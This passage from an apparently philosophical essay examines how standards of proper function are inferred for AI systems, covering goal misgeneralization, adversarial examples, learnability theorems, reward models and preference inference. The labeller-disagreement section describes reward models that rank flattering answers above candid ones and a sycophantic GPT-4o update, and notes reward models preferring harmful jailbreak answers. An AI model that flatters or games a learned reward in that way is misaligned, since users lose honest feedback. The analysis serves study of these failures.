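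Whether the agent malfunctioned depends on which part of it we consider. Running to the right survived training because it led to coins. If the coin had been elsewhere during training, running to the end of the level would have earned nothing, so by Sober's test, training selected the running for getting coins. By that standard, a run that misses the coin fails to do what it is supposed to do. But the agent may have had no state that detected coins well. If it had a state that responded to the end of the level, then on a view like Neander's that was the state's function, and the state responded correctly during testing. Similarly, the frog's eye works properly when it responds to a pellet, even though the frog gets no food.

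The researchers wanted the agent to get the coin, so by their intentions it failed. All copies of the agent would share the fault, so the fault is in the design rather than in a particular copy. Yet every training run looked exemplary, and someone who watched only those runs could not have told whether the agent was good at finding coins or at reaching the end of the level.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the inside of a related agent, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese always lay in a small region at the top right. When it lay elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. Eleven channels, which are parts of a layer, tracked the cheese's location, and altering them partly steered the agent towards chosen places. So an agent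 that misses the cheese may still represent its location and make some use of it, and an observer who concluded from a few bad runs that the agent only sought the corner would have been wrong.

A language model can make a similar mistake from a few examples. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the model Gopher example dialogues in which an assistant asked the user for two missing numbers and then worked out a sum. When they gave it a sum with nothing missing, it still asked a needless question before answering, such as what the number 6 was. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask something first". If a prompt can give a model's states a temporary function, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, this prompt didn't determine which function.

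### Features that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, a classifier might label an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though a person would still see a dog. For years, many researchers assumed such errors were simply flaws in the networks.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They suspected that ordinary photographs contain patterns people don't notice, which help predict the right label but can be reversed by tiny changes to the image. To find out, they took training images, chose a new label for each at random, and altered each image slightly until an existing classifier gave it that label. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images with the new labels. Almost all of these labels looked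 wrong to a person.

The new classifier nevertheless did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original images. On a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection, the new classifier scored 87.9% and one trained on the original images scored 96.6%.

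In a second, stricter version of the experiment, the researchers relabelled every image with the next class in a fixed order, so that all the dogs, for example, might be labelled as frogs. Anything the classifier learned from the visible shape of a dog would then mislead it on ordinary photographs. It still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, so it must have used patterns too faint for people to see.

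This makes the altered photograph of a dog seem very similar to the pellet case. Training favoured a state that responds to a faint pattern, because the pattern usually appeared in photographs of cats. Someone then added the pattern to a photograph of a dog. On Neander's approach, the state correctly registered the pattern. On Millikan's, the state's content depends on what later stages needed to produce the right label, so the state misrepresented the dog as a cat. The developers and anyone relying on the classifier to identify dogs would agree with Millikan's verdict.

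Some adversarial examples work differently. In a 2019 discussion of the paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool a classifier but contain no pattern that helps a new classifier label ordinary images. These seem closer to the damaged frog that fires at a rock. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the invisible patterns are much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in the missing parts of an image. They conclude that the patterns are shortcuts particular to one way of training. If so, a classifier that uses them still does what its training selected for, but it has learned less about cats than its score suggests.

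Cameron Buckner (2020) proposes a third possibility in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*. He uses "artefact" to mean a product of how an instrument processes its input, not a tool. Lens flare from the sun is an example. The flare isn't an object in the scene, but the lens isn't broken, and someone who understands lenses can use the flare to work out where the sun was. The patterns that classifiers use might likewise arise from the way networks process images and still be informative. Buckner thinks we need to know which patterns are artefacts before we decide whether to correct for them or rely on them.

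It is hard to tell which features a network uses from its correct and incorrect classifications alone. A person could compare thousands of correctly labelled cats with dogs that the network mistook for cats and never see what the images had in common. Ilyas and colleagues found the shared features by changing the images and training again. No one can do the same for a frog, because that would require changing the conditions its ancestors lived in and rerunning their evolution.

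## Learning a standard from examples labelled good or bad

Suppose an expert has sorted specimens of a kind into good and defective, and an observer has to work out the standard from them. For some standards, the observer can't be sure of learning the standard from the good specimens alone, however many she sees, even though they show what the thing is supposed to be like.

### What good specimens can't rule out

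Suppose an apprentice in a necklace workshop knows that the owner either accepts necklaces up to some maximum number of beads or accepts any length, but she doesn't know which. She sees only necklaces he has accepted, and the longest so far has twenty beads. The maximum may be twenty or some higher number, or there may be no maximum.

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied this kind of problem with languages instead of necklaces. He treated a language as a set of strings of symbols, and a learner as any rule for turning the strings seen so far into a guess at the whole set. The strings arrive one at a time in any order, and every string in the language arrives at least once. The learner succeeds if its guess is always correct from some point on. Gold proved that if a class contains every finite language and at least one infinite one, no learner that sees only strings from the language can succeed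 with every language in the class.

The same proof works for the necklaces. As Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains, it needs only an endless series of ever larger sets, each containing the one before, and one more set that contains exactly what they contain between them. Here the series is "at most one bead", "at most two beads" and so on, and the extra set is "any number of beads". An owner who wanted to fool the apprentice could proceed like this:

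1. He shows her one-bead necklaces until she guesses that the maximum is one.
2. He adds two-bead necklaces until she guesses that the maximum is two, then three-bead necklaces, and so on.
3. If she never makes the next guess, he keeps showing her necklaces up to that length forever. That length is then the true maximum, and she never settles on it.
4. If she always makes the next guess, necklaces of every length eventually appear. There is then no maximum, and she never settles on that because her guess keeps changing.

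The owner doesn't need to know how the apprentice guesses, because the proof requires only that each way of guessing fails on some sequence. An apprentice who always guesses that the maximum is the longest length so far will be right if there is a maximum but wrong if there isn't, and one who always guesses that there is no maximum will be wrong if there is one. A better memory, a preference for simple rules, or noticing that no long necklace has turned up yet wouldn't be enough, because the theorem covers every possible learner.

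Suppose the owner also shows her the necklaces he rejects, and that every possible necklace eventually appears with a label. Until she sees a reject, she can guess that there is no maximum. After that, she can guess one bead fewer than the shortest reject so far. If the maximum is twenty, a rejected necklace of twenty-one beads will eventually turn up, and from then on she will always be right. If there is no maximum, she will be right from the start. Gold proved that labels of this kind also make some very large classes of languages learnable.

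Only a defective specimen can show that a guess about the standard is too broad, because every good specimen fits such a guess. Good specimens are enough to expose a guess that is too narrow, since one will eventually fall outside it.

Background knowledge can sometimes replace rejected examples. If the apprentice knew that there was a maximum length, she could learn it from accepted necklaces alone by always guessing the longest length so far. The general condition, which Dana Angluin worked out in 1980, is that each candidate standard must have a finite set of specimens that fits it and fits no narrower candidate. "Any number of beads" has no such set, because any finite collection of necklaces has a longest one and so also fits a standard with that length as its maximum.

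Johnson warns against concluding from Gold's theorem that children need to hear labelled mistakes to learn to talk. Gold's learner has unlimited time but must succeed with every possible order of sentences, however unhelpful. A child needs to succeed only in ordinary surroundings, after about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate, and her language only has to end up very close to her parents'. Johnson compares the theorem with Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator could compute every truth of arithmetic, since calculators are useful despite that limit. For the same reason, someone studying hearts or hammers may do well with only good specimens, though success isn't guaranteed.

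### Telling true statements from false ones

The theorem is also relevant to the invented citation. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) treat the set of true statements as an unknown language. A detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether a language model would produce any given statement. It must eventually work out whether the model ever produces a false one. They prove that this is possible for exactly those collections of candidate languages that a learner could identify in Gold's sense, so true statements alone are usually not enough. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, the task is possible for every countable collection.

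In the librarian's case, for example, a detector that had seen only real references might adopt the rule that anything with a plausible author, title and journal is real. Real references can't contradict that rule, so the detector would need at least one plausible reference labelled as invented to show that the rule is wrong.

Producing good examples is easier than learning the standard. Karbasi and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner who sees only good examples can eventually keep producing new good ones. An apprentice could therefore learn to make good pieces reliably and still be unable to tell which of her colleagues' pieces the owner would reject.

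Karbasi and colleagues interpret their result as support for training on human feedback. It supports this only if the feedback is accurate, because they assume that every statement is either true or false and that their detector receives the correct label for each one. Raters who reward a confident fabrication supply the wrong label, and the theorem does not cover that case.

### Robots that learn from failure

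Bad specimens also help when there is no guarantee of seeing every case. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from an expert's behaviour, but many different rewards would explain the same good behaviour. If an expert always steers a robot well clear of people, her routes may not show how bad it would be to hit someone.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) presents a method that learns from both successful and failed attempts. A failure can be ambiguous because the label "failed" applies to the whole attempt, even when only part of it went wrong. For example, a robot might reach the right place but knock someone over on the way.

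Their method describes each situation by a list of features, such as being close to a person, and gives each feature two weights:

reward = Σ (wᴰ + wᶠ) × feature

It adjusts the weights wᴰ until the learner's behaviour shows each feature as often as the successful attempts do. The weights wᶠ come from the failures:

wᶠ = (how often the learner shows the feature − how often the failures show it) / λ

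If a feature appears more often in the failures than in the learner's behaviour, wᶠ is negative, and the learner is pushed further away from that feature. The number λ starts large, so that failures have little effect at first, and then shrinks. When successes and failures share a feature, such as reaching the target, the learner comes to show it about as often as both do, so wᶠ stays small and the failures do little to discourage it.

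Shiarlis and colleagues tried this in a simulation in which a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. The learner given only successes inferred that being near the obstacle made no difference to the reward. With failures added, it inferred low rewards there. The method also did better than learning from successes alone when the failed attempts hit the obstacle but still reached the target. It kept its advantage with successes from up to 2,000 starting positions and failures from only five.

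They then used 47 recordings of an expert driving a real robot towards one person while politely avoiding another. For safety, they produced 59 failures in a simulator by deliberately driving the robot into people, following them or standing too close. The combined method again did better, but this test is weaker than it sounds because nobody knew the true rewards for polite driving. The researchers inferred one set of rewards from the good recordings and another from the failures, treated both as the truth, and tested the methods on data generated from them.

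Someone who drives a robot rudely on purpose already knows what rude driving is. The researchers also chose the features, which described the robot's position and direction relative to the target and the person. If motor noise had made a trip rude, the robot could not have learned this from any number of failures, because the features did not include noise.

Later work has relied even more on failures. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) describes a method that rewards a system for behaving differently from past failures. It performed about as well as existing methods.

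### Turning comparisons into scores

Most chatbot answers are neither simply good nor simply defective, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each one a consistent mark. Developers therefore show labellers pairs of answers to the same request and train a reward model on their choices. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that

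P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives answers A and B the same score, it predicts that labellers will choose each one half the time. If A scores one point more, the predicted share choosing A is 73%, and if A scores two points more, it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers can then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

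The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change its result. The scores therefore rank answers without showing where good ones end and defective ones begin. The best of three answers about a medicine could still be dangerous. Boorse needed a convention for how far below average an organ must perform to count as diseased. A developer who wants to call an answer a malfunction needs a similar cut-off, which comparisons don't supply.

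The choice of pairs matters too. If labellers compare answer A only with B, and C only with D, their choices don't show whether A is better than C. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) finds that the number of comparisons a developer needs depends on how well the comparisons connect the answers to one another and how large the differences between answers are.

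Pukdee and colleagues also ask what the scores mean. Suppose a developer uses one program to write good answers and another to write bad ones, and always labels the first program's answer as the winner. If the programs write independently, then with enough data the score of an answer is, up to a constant,

r = log(probability that the good program writes it / probability that the bad program writes it)

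An answer scores about 1.1 if the good program is three times as likely as the other to write it. The score measures only how strong the evidence is that one program wrote the answer rather than the other, and whoever chose the programs decided which one was good.

Labellers' preferences may not fit any set of scores. If most labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no scores can reproduce all three majorities. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the labellers' choices, and that pairs which appear more often in the data have more influence on those scores. Two developers with the same labellers could therefore get different rankings by asking about different pairs.

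### Answers unlike the labelled ones

A reward model also has to score answers that no labeller saw. Training makes this harder, because it moves the chatbot towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answer that were rare among the labelled pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the resulting mismatch the reward-model generalization gap. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers usually win. That rule could fit the labelled pairs well but fail once the chatbot has learned to pad everything it writes. This is the same problem as in the example of the coin at the end of the level, with length as the feature that went along with success.

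Developers usually test the reward model on labelled pairs held back from training, but those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. The same text warns that a model can predict held-back choices accurately overall while failing systematically for a minority of raters.

*RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on a wider range of preferences. The best model chose the preferred answer from a pair 69.97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and found the best of several answers 49.27% of the time. The test kept correctness constant and varied only style, so these results suggest that a reward model is a fairly poor guide to what people with different tastes would choose. They don't measure how well reward models spot wrong answers.

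### Paired answers in OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers also publish labelled examples for people to read. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), the Spec illustrates its principles with short requests, usually followed by one answer that complies with the principles and one that doesn't. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer starts on the plan, while the other begins with ethical questions about the business.

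Many people would have labelled those two answers the other way round. Even with the labels, the pair could illustrate several rules, such as "don't ask questions first" or "always help tobacco companies". This is the qua problem from the naming of the echidna, and OpenAI solves it with a description. The example appears under the heading "Assume best intentions", and a caption explains that the bad answer violates the principle because it emphasizes the need for an ethical justification.

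OpenAI uses few examples and often chooses hard requests close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Such cases locate the line more precisely than clear-cut ones do, but choosing them requires already knowing roughly where it is.

OpenAI also considers whether a very capable model could work out the right behaviour from a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe". It thinks intelligence can often replace detailed rules in a subject like mathematics, where success is objective, but can't settle trade-offs between values on its own. It adds that making the intended behaviour public helps people tell whether something a model does is "a bug or a feature". This is close to asking whether the behaviour is a malfunction.

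In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. A small part of the improvement since GPT-4o is due to OpenAI judging older models by newer policies. The figures measure how well the models meet OpenAI's standard, and someone who disagreed with OpenAI about the tobacco company would count some successes as failures.

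### When labellers disagree

A man asks a chatbot whether his first novel is ready to send to publishers. It isn't. The chatbot could tell him so candidly, flatter him, or refuse to judge. Suppose that 60% of labellers rank the answers candid, flattering, refusal, and the other 40% rank them flattering, refusal, candid. If the developers compare all the pairs equally often, the answers win at these rates:

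| Answer | Against candid | Against flattering | Against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Most labellers prefer the candid answer to either of the others, but the flattering answer has the highest average and the highest Bradley-Terry score. If the refusal scores 0, the best fit gives the candid answer about 1.24 and the flattering one about 1.55. The reward model would then predict that labellers choose the flattering answer over the candid one 58% of the time, although they actually choose the candid one 60% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't correct this. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to flatter, a fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

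In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is. They prove that training with hidden context ranks answers by their average win rate, given unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to learn any scores. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a well-known voting rule, so the developers have in effect chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realizing it.

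The refusal affects the result even though it comes last. If labellers had compared only the candid and flattering answers, the candid one would have won. The majority could also have made the candid answer win by falsely claiming to prefer the refusal to the flattering answer. The flattering answer's average would then have dropped to 0.4 and the refusal's risen to 0.5, with the candid answer still at 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

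The flattering answer is not obviously the wrong winner. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of labellers rank the candid answer last, and someone who values compromise might be content with it. Majority rule has its own problems, because it ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Leaving out the grants slightly improves the answers for the majority but badly harms students who depend on them. The average win rate and majority rule both favour leaving them out.

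A developer might prefer to choose the answer that does the most good on average. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always identify that answer from comparisons, even with unlimited data. A labeller who barely prefers one answer gives the same label as a labeller whose education depends on it.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions that labellers receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public set of comparisons in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time. This fell to 25.1% for a model trained on both sets of labels and 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness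 labels, but the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers to ordinary requests.

The proposed remedy is to train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range suggests labellers disagree. In one version, judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without making the model worse at recognizing helpful ones. The method doesn't require knowing which instructions each labeller followed. But giving the low end priority is a choice, and here it favours caution over helpfulness.

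The labels already reflect a standard, or a mixture of several, and training extends it to new answers. So none of these methods reveals what a chatbot's answers are supposed to be like. If the developers had hired only labellers from the 40%, the same method would have ranked the candid answer last, even though the three answers and the man's novel would have been the same.

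## Learning a standard when the examples are not labelled

Even when nobody has labelled the examples, an observer can notice when one differs from the rest. In software, noticing such differences has helped to uncover hundreds of real faults.

### Rules that most code follows

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for errors in Linux and OpenBSD, two open-source operating systems. Operating system code has to follow many rules, but the developers had written down few of them, so the researchers tried to infer the rules from the code itself.

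Sometimes a piece of code contradicts itself. A pointer is a variable that holds the location of some data. A null pointer doesn't point to any data, so a program that tries to follow one usually crashes. One Linux driver checked whether a pointer was null and, if it was, followed it anyway to get details for an error message. An observer can tell from this code alone that it is a mistake, whatever the pointer is for, if she assumes that the programmer didn't want a crash.

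Breaking a rule doesn't always produce a contradiction. For example, code often has to lock a piece of data before changing it, so that nothing else changes it at the same time, and unlock it afterwards. Somebody who had never heard of locks would see only that one function call often follows another, which could be a coincidence. But if the second call follows the first in 999 places out of 1,000, the remaining place is probably a mistake. Engler and colleagues rank such exceptions by

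z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of places where the supposed rule applies, e is the number that follow it, and p₀ is the share expected to follow it, which they usually set at 0.9. The value of z is about 10.4 if 999 of 1,000 places follow the rule, 3 if 99 of 100 do, 0 if 9 of 10 do, and −1 if 3 of 4 do. A single exception therefore looks more suspicious the more places follow the rule.

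The researchers first tried choosing a cut-off for z and treating every rule above it as real. A low cut-off produced a flood of false alarms, and a high one found nothing interesting. They did better by sorting the exceptions and reading down the list until too many were false alarms. Their main searches, some of which looked for contradictions and some for exceptions, gave these results:

| Search | Code | Errors | False alarms |
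|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory or pointless tests of null pointers | Linux | 205 | 40 |
| Results used without a check for failure | Linux and OpenBSD | 195 | 37 |
| Memory used after the program has released it | Linux | 23 | 11 |
| One half of a pair of calls missing | Linux | 23 | 11 |

Engler and colleagues decided themselves which warnings were real, and they admit that, as outsiders, they could have been mistaken. But they reported almost all of the errors to the developers, and many fixes followed immediately. These fixes are better evidence than the ranking alone, because the developers know what the code is supposed to do.

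The searches also relied on more than frequencies. The researchers chose which kinds of rule to look for, such as "a must be paired with b", and favoured functions with words like "lock" and "free" in their names. Programmers choose such names to tell one another what the code is for, whereas anatomists studying the heart had no such labels to help them.

Still, the method found at least one kind of error that nobody on the team had thought of. When a Linux function failed, it returned an error code that looked like a valid pointer. The search wrongly flagged a part of the code that handled this correctly. The researchers worked out why and found another part that tested only for null, so it missed the failure and corrupted the computer's memory. They call this one of the worst errors they have seen.

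### When most specimens share the fault

The statistical searches assume that most code is right. Engler and colleagues write that "Programmers are usually right". This is reasonable for a widely used operating system, which wouldn't run if most of its code were wrong. But somebody has to know this about Linux before starting the search, and it may not be true of an unfamiliar kind of thing.

It isn't always true of particular rules in Linux either, because programmers copy one another. One faulty pattern turned up in twenty places, and five device drivers had the same missing unlock. The formula counts each copy as independent evidence, although they all come from one programmer's mistake. If copying had spread a missing unlock to 95 places out of 100, the method wouldn't flag any of the 95. Engler and colleagues often test the opposite of a rule too. Here the opposite rule, "never unlock",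 would score about 1.7, and the method would list the five correct places as errors.

Programmers can also keep following a rule after the reason for it has gone. In one commercial system, an early version of a function could fail, so the code that called it checked for failure. A later version couldn't fail, but programmers kept the vestigial checks and copied them into new code. If enough of the code had kept them, a search that treats the most common practice as correct would have reported the places without a check as errors, even though only those places fitted the new version.

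### A template and a list of exceptions

A more general way to look for a standard in unlabelled specimens doesn't require anyone to choose the kinds of rule beforehand. The observer tries to describe all the specimens in as short a message as possible, and the message's length includes the description of any pattern she uses. This is the idea behind the minimum description length principle in statistics.

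Suppose the archaeologist has 100 keys from one workshop and has recorded 16 yes-or-no traits of each, such as whether the metal is hard. Listing every trait of every key takes 100 × 16 = 1,600 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. But she notices that 80 of the keys are identical and that each of the other 20 differs from them in a single trait. She can then send:

- the common form, as a template (16 bits);
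- which keys are exceptions (about 72 bits, using a code suited to a rate of one in five);
- which trait is different in each exception (20 × 4 = 80 bits, since four bits can pick out one trait in 16).

The total is about 168 bits, little more than a tenth of the original number. The template also looks like a standard, and the listed exceptions, such as a key with a missing tooth, look like its defective specimens.

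But if the workshop had used bad metal and the 80 common keys are all soft, the template includes softness. A hard key is then listed as an exception, along with the key with the missing tooth, even though it may be the only one that still turns a lock. Boorse's statistical account has the same problem with a disease that nearly everyone has. The method also lacks Boorse's qualifier "at least", which kept an unusually good heart from counting as diseased, so it treats an exception the same way whether it is better or worse than the common form.

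The archaeologist could also describe the same keys as hard keys that bad metal has softened. The template would then be a hard key, and she would need four more bits to say which trait has changed in the whole batch, for a total of about 172 bits. Nearly all the keys are defective under this description but not under the first, yet it is only four bits longer. The difference would still be four bits if she had a million keys.

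Keys from other workshops could reverse this result. If she has already described a hard key of the same pattern, she can describe the soft batch as "that pattern, but soft" instead of spelling out a new template. This saves bits and makes softness an exception. However, she must first have decided that all these keys belong in one collection, and she learns from the shorter message only that the soft batch is unusual.

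### The shortest program with a purpose in it

The dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, in which the hammer became a doorstop, develops a stronger version of this idea. Its speakers are Ramana Kumar, Steve Petersen and John Wentworth. Put exactly, Wentworth's test for whether an object looks optimized asks whether the shortest program that generates it has the form

argmax over x of objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

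Here argmax picks whatever scores highest on the objective. The program also has to be much shorter than any program of a different form.

This could solve the problem of the soft keys. Suppose that "the key that best opens this kind of lock" takes only eight bits, because the archaeologist has already described the lock, and that it determines all 16 traits of a good key. A soft key doesn't open the lock best, so she needs four bits to say that the batch is soft. Her total falls to about 164 bits, less than the 168 for the soft template. Softness would now be a defect under the shortest description, even though nearly every specimen is soft. But if she had never seen a lock and needed 30 more bits to describe one, the total would be about 194, and the soft template would again give the shortest description.

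Petersen tests the proposal with driftwood. He imagines spending decades collecting pieces that happen to fit together into an almost solid sphere, and asks whether they are *supposed to* fit together. Wentworth answers that the pile is, though the pieces weren't while they lay scattered around the world. He would still say yes if the same pile had washed ashore by chance, because the purpose is meant to be in the arrangement and not in its history. By the same reasoning, Swampman's heart is for pumping. If someone moves the pieces apart, the purpose fades gradually because it explains less and less of where they are.

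Wentworth also gives the example of a neural network that has learned to play the board game Go. Listing its weights one by one would take an enormous message. A much shorter message would describe the network's size and training objective, then list the remaining differences, which would look random because training starts from random weights. This claim about trained networks is plausible, though the dialogue doesn't measure any. The description identifies the training objective, which may differ from what people deployed the network to do.

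Real things are rarely the best possible, so Wentworth suggests replacing the maximum with something like a choice among the best few options. This allows for a heart that is slightly worse than it could be, but it also makes the proposal less precise, since a mediocre specimen may be among the best few for several different purposes.

All three speakers recognize that the answer depends on background knowledge. Physicists can describe much of nature as minimizing a quantity called action, so in a sense everything is already optimized for something. Wentworth therefore counts only how much a further purpose shortens the description. People who know different things may then find different purposes. Kumar rather likes this, because he had worried that the original proposal was too objective and left no room for real ambiguity in what a hammer is for. Petersen places the result somewhere between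 objective and subjective, since two people with the same background knowledge can still be wrong about which description is shorter.

Petersen also wonders whether they have lost the norm, the sense in which a thing is "supposed to" do something. Even if a heart is best described as the product of optimization for pumping, it may not follow that the heart ought to pump. Kumar suggests that things that work for purposes we care about are supposed to keep working. That would restore the norm, but the norm would then come from what we care about, and it wouldn't cover the coronavirus's spike protein, which has a function that nobody wants it to perform.

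A reader commenting on the dialogue adds that a thing works only in certain circumstances, which are hard to derive from the thing itself. A hammer left among a machine's gears may wreck the machine, but we know that hammers aren't for this because we know how people hold them and what nails are. The commenter doubts that even a superintelligence trained only to predict the shapes of molecules could work out what a hammer is for.

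### One behaviour, many goals

Wentworth's program assumes that the system is good at whatever it is for. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that working out what the system is for becomes much harder if it can also be systematically bad at it. The paper is about how a machine could infer what people want from their behaviour, but the argument applies to anything we describe as pursuing a goal imperfectly.

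Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy, π, specifies what she does in every possible situation. Her reward function, R, specifies how much she values each action in each situation. Her planner, p, turns what she values into what she does, and contains all her good sense, bad habits and blind spots. The three are consistent when p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help.

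Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain, except when she is late. Most people would say that she wants to stay dry and is forgetful when she hurries. But several other pairs of goal and planner give exactly the same behaviour:

| Decomposition | What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | to stay dry | sensibly, but she forgets things when late |
| Rational | to do exactly what she does | perfectly |
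| Anti-rational | not to do what she does | as badly as possible |
| Goal-free | nothing | she follows a fixed habit |
| Reversed | to get wet | she does what someone who wanted to stay dry, but was forgetful, would do |

The rational version assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-rational version negates that reward, and its planner picks the action with the lowest. The goal-free version has no rewards, and its planner just outputs π.

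These pairs agree about what she will do in any weather but disagree about which of her actions are mistakes. If she is rational, she wanted to leave the umbrella behind, whereas if she is anti-rational, everything she does is a mistake. A helpful friend would remind her about the umbrella on the intended reading and hide it on the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that he has no safe choice either. Whatever he does, his shortfall for some goal will be at least half the largest shortfall possible for any goal.

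One would hope that the intended pair is simply the least contrived. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, which is known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any pair gives the woman's behaviour in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
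2. A few extra instructions turn the behaviour into the rational, anti-rational or goal-free pair. So these three are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward function turns the intended pair into the reversed one. So those two are about equally simple.

The result depends on the programming language, because somebody could design a language in which the intended pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the extra instructions be short. This seems fair, since a language like that would have the answer built into it.

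Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. The result still holds when the program's running time is counted as well as its length, with some adjustment to how the planner reads the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three of the simple pairs. But a pair that meets this requirement could still describe the woman as goal-free in half of all situations and rational in the other half, and there is no reason to think the intended pair is simpler.

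### How strong the result is

The three steps show that simplicity doesn't clearly favour the intended pair, but not that it favours the others. It would favour the others only if the intended pair were noticeably more complex than the behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair must contain a lot of information about a person's biases. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what someone wants would have to specify the size of each such error. The rational and goal-free pairs don't need this information because they contain no errors. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and that philosophers and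 economists have long failed to find a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour.

Critics reply that these points show that the intended pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. If people do act on goals and biases, that program might include those goals and biases. The rational and goal-free pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended one, because they are built from the behaviour. The critics also think the argument proves too much, since the history of the universe can be split into laws and starting conditions in equally silly ways, such as an empty start and a law that lists every event. Physicists still prefer simple laws, and that preference seems to work.

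The first reply seems right, but it leaves the conjecture open. It also gives little reassurance about the reversed pair, because even if the intended pair is the simplest, it is simpler by only a few symbols, and a slightly different language might change the order. The comparison with physics is weaker. A physicist can test a law on new cases, but π already covers what the woman would do in every case, including imaginary ones, so no further test of her behaviour could count against any row of the table.

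The result poses only a limited problem for Wentworth's proposal. The proposal excludes the rational pair because a goal of "doing exactly this" takes as long to describe as the thing itself, so it doesn't shorten the description. It also excludes the reversed reading, because his program always maximizes. But always maximizing means assuming a nearly perfect planner. This works well for a good key, but if something fails in a regular way, the shortest program may include the failure in the purpose. The agent in the coin experiment would probably count as excellent at reaching the end of the level.

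### Assumptions that bring back an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Since behaviour and simplicity alone can't explain this agreement, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

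The most common assumption is that people are rational apart from random noise, so the better an option is for them, the more often they choose it. This excludes both the reversed and the anti-rational readings. But the woman's forgetfulness isn't random, because it happens whenever she is late. An observer who made this assumption would probably conclude that she doesn't mind getting wet on those days.

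Researchers can instead build in particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention 2015 work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to the near future. This works only for biases researchers have thought of. A later method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to systematic errors in the data. It still depends on the initial assumption that people tend to pursue their preferences rather than act against them.

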